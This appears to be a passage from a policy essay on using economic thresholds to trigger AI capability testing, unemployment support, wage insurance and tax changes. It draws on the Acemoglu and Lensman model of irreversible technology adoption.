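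A threshold's legal effect depends on whether "and" or "or" joins it to the other conditions. The state laws impose their strictest duties if a company has trained a large model *and* has revenue above $500 million, so companies with lower revenue have lighter duties. A backstop would require new tests if a regular test is due *or* the economic figure is high.

Suppose capability tests catch 80% of dangerous models and an economic threshold eventually catches 50%, independently of the tests. A rule that requires both signals catches 40% of dangerous models, while a rule that requires only one catches 90%, which is 10 percentage points more than the tests alone. Those extra detections may come late because the economic signal lags, but they are still useful if the model is still in use.

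A backstop could look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Quantity | The yearly value of work that a developer's AI agents do with people supplying no more than 5% of the usual human time, including internal use at list prices |
| Level | $1 billion, and each doubling after that |
| Measurer | An independent auditor, every quarter, with access to contracts and usage records |
| Who declares it | The regulator, which can also order an early audit |
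| Action | Within 30 days, outside testers check the developer's most capable model, released or not, for help with cyberattacks, help with biological weapons and the ability to automate AI research |

Suppose a developer bills customers $240 million in one quarter for work by its agents. The auditor samples the contracts and finds that people did more than 5% of the work in jobs that brought in 30% of the money. Excluding those jobs leaves $168 million. The developer's own staff used another $110 million worth of the agents' unsupervised work. The total is $278 million for the quarter, or about $1.1 billion a year, so the new tests go ahead. Without the internal use, the annual figure would have been $672 million, below the threshold.

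The developer could keep serving customers during the tests, but it couldn't release a stronger model until the testers had reported. If they found a dangerous ability, the rules for that ability would apply, such as tighter security or limits on who can use the model. If they found none, the developer would return to its regular schedule. A later fall in revenue would not cancel a test or relax any rule.

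The $1 billion threshold is as arbitrary as any other economic threshold, but setting it at the wrong level does little damage here. If it is too low, the developer runs some unnecessary tests, and if it is too high, the regular tests still take place.

Those regular tests would have to be frequent. Even if a developer's agent revenue triples every year, the backstop would be used only about once every seven and a half months, and models can improve a great deal in that time.

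### Unemployment support, taxes and redistribution

Lagging measures are much better suited to economic policy. Unemployment support is meant to help people who have lost their jobs, so a government can reasonably wait until unemployment rises before it spends more. If the help comes two months late, the government can pay people what they missed.

Governments already use triggers of this kind. In the US, the Extended Benefits programme gives people extra weeks of unemployment payments when unemployment in their state passes set levels. In 2019, the economist Claudia Sahm proposed automatic payments to households once the three-month average unemployment rate rises at least half a percentage point above its low of the previous year. From a low of 4.0%, the payments would begin at 4.5%. Neither trigger depends on whether AI, trade or interest rates caused the job losses, which is sensible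 because people who lose their jobs need the same help in each case.

A trigger for unemployment support still has to work quickly. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* cites research suggesting that up to 90% of job losses from automation happen in the first year of a recession. A legislature that began drafting a programme after the losses appeared would miss most of that year. It would do better to pass the law and set up the payments in advance, so that only the starting date depends on the statistics.

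Unemployment figures also leave out people who keep working for less money. Wage insurance replaces part of each person's lost pay. If someone loses a $60,000 job and takes one that pays $40,000, a scheme that covers half the difference would pay them $10,000 a year for a limited time. Because the drop in that person's pay triggers the payments, they would start even if AI lowered wages without raising unemployment.

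AI companies have begun to link policies to different economic outcomes. Anthropic has outlined nine categories of policy ideas for possible economic scenarios, covering workforce development, permits, fiscal policy and social services. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic says it is willing to help fund the responses it recommends. It has committed $200 million to a fund for research trials and evaluations of promising policies. Anthropic has an obvious interest in the tax proposals, so governments have good reason to design their own.

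A government could introduce its policies in phases, with a slower measure for each more drastic step:

| What the statistics show | What the government does |
|---|---|
| Junior hiring in occupations exposed to AI falls by 10% in a year | Pays for retraining and starts wage insurance |
| Average unemployment rises by half a percentage point | Extends unemployment benefits |
| Labour's share of national income stays below 55% for two years | Raises taxes on capital and distributes part of the revenue |

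The thresholds are only examples, but the order of the policies is deliberate. Retraining is cheap and easy to stop, so it can start on an early, uncertain signal, while a permanent change to the tax system should wait for stronger evidence.

Taxes might have to change if workers receive a smaller share of national income. Suppose a government taxes income from work at 25% and income from capital at 15%. If 60% of national income goes to workers, it collects 21% of national income. If labour's share falls to 45%, as it does in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, it collects 19.5%. Raising the tax on capital to about 17.7% would bring the total back to 21%. If AI has made the economy larger, the government may collect more money than before even at the lower percentage, but it may also have many more people to support.

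National statistics are good enough for these decisions because a government can correct a mistaken tax rate the following year and doesn't need to know what the newest unreleased model can do.

### Why waiting for wide adoption can be costly

Waiting to act does more harm when people can't easily stop using a technology. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) built an economic model of this problem in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. Their example is secondary education, where it may be impossible to withdraw chatbots even if they turn out to harm learning.

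In the model, each sector of the economy chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. If that happens, sectors that have adopted it want to switch back, but some can't. The harm grows with the technology's capabilities.

A sector should adopt the new technology only when today's gain from using it exceeds the expected loss:

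expected loss = chance per year of a disaster × chance of being unable to switch back × lasting cost of being stuck

The lasting cost includes the harm and the output that the old technology would have produced. As years pass without a disaster, people can become more confident that none is coming. In the paper's example, the initial probability of a disaster is 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. The probability falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and to about 3% after 40.

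Adoption should therefore start slowly and speed up later. In the example, half of the sectors that adopt can't switch back, and the harm ranges from one to five times what a sector produces. If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, then by the model's formula about 3% of sectors should be using the new technology after 20 years, 29% after 30 and 78% after 40. If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year instead, only about 30% should be using it after 40 years.

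A technology that improves faster should spread more slowly only if its potential damage is large. Faster improvement also makes a disaster more harmful, and a short delay sacrifices relatively little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. If the potential damage is small, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

Without regulation, firms adopt the technology too quickly because they get the profits but bear only part of the harm. For instance, a social media company might profit from AI-generated disinformation that damages democracy. The paper considers a tax on using the technology, and a ban in the most dangerous sectors until people know more about the risks.

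The higher the threshold for an economic trigger, the more AI adoption can become irreversible before it fires. If half of adopters can't switch back, a trigger that fires when 50% of the economy uses AI lets 25% of the economy get stuck, compared with 5% for a trigger that fires at 10%. AI is also more capable by the time the later trigger fires, so each stuck sector suffers more harm.

The paper's figures are not a timetable for AI, because the true values are very uncertain, as Acemoglu and Lensman stress. They also assume that society learns about the risks equally fast however few sectors use the technology. If using AI in a few sectors reveals its dangers sooner, some early adoption is worth the risk. The economic model covers only harm from adoption, so it doesn't apply to a dangerous AI system that never leaves its developer.

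Adoption figures can still help if regulators collect them by sector and act while adoption is low. By the time 60% of hospitals rely on AI for diagnosis, some may have no staff left who remember how to do the work without it. A health regulator could, for example, act at 10%, requiring every hospital that uses AI for diagnosis to keep enough trained staff to work without it and to practise switching it off once a year. That would reduce the chance of getting stuck, which in the model makes earlier adoption safer.
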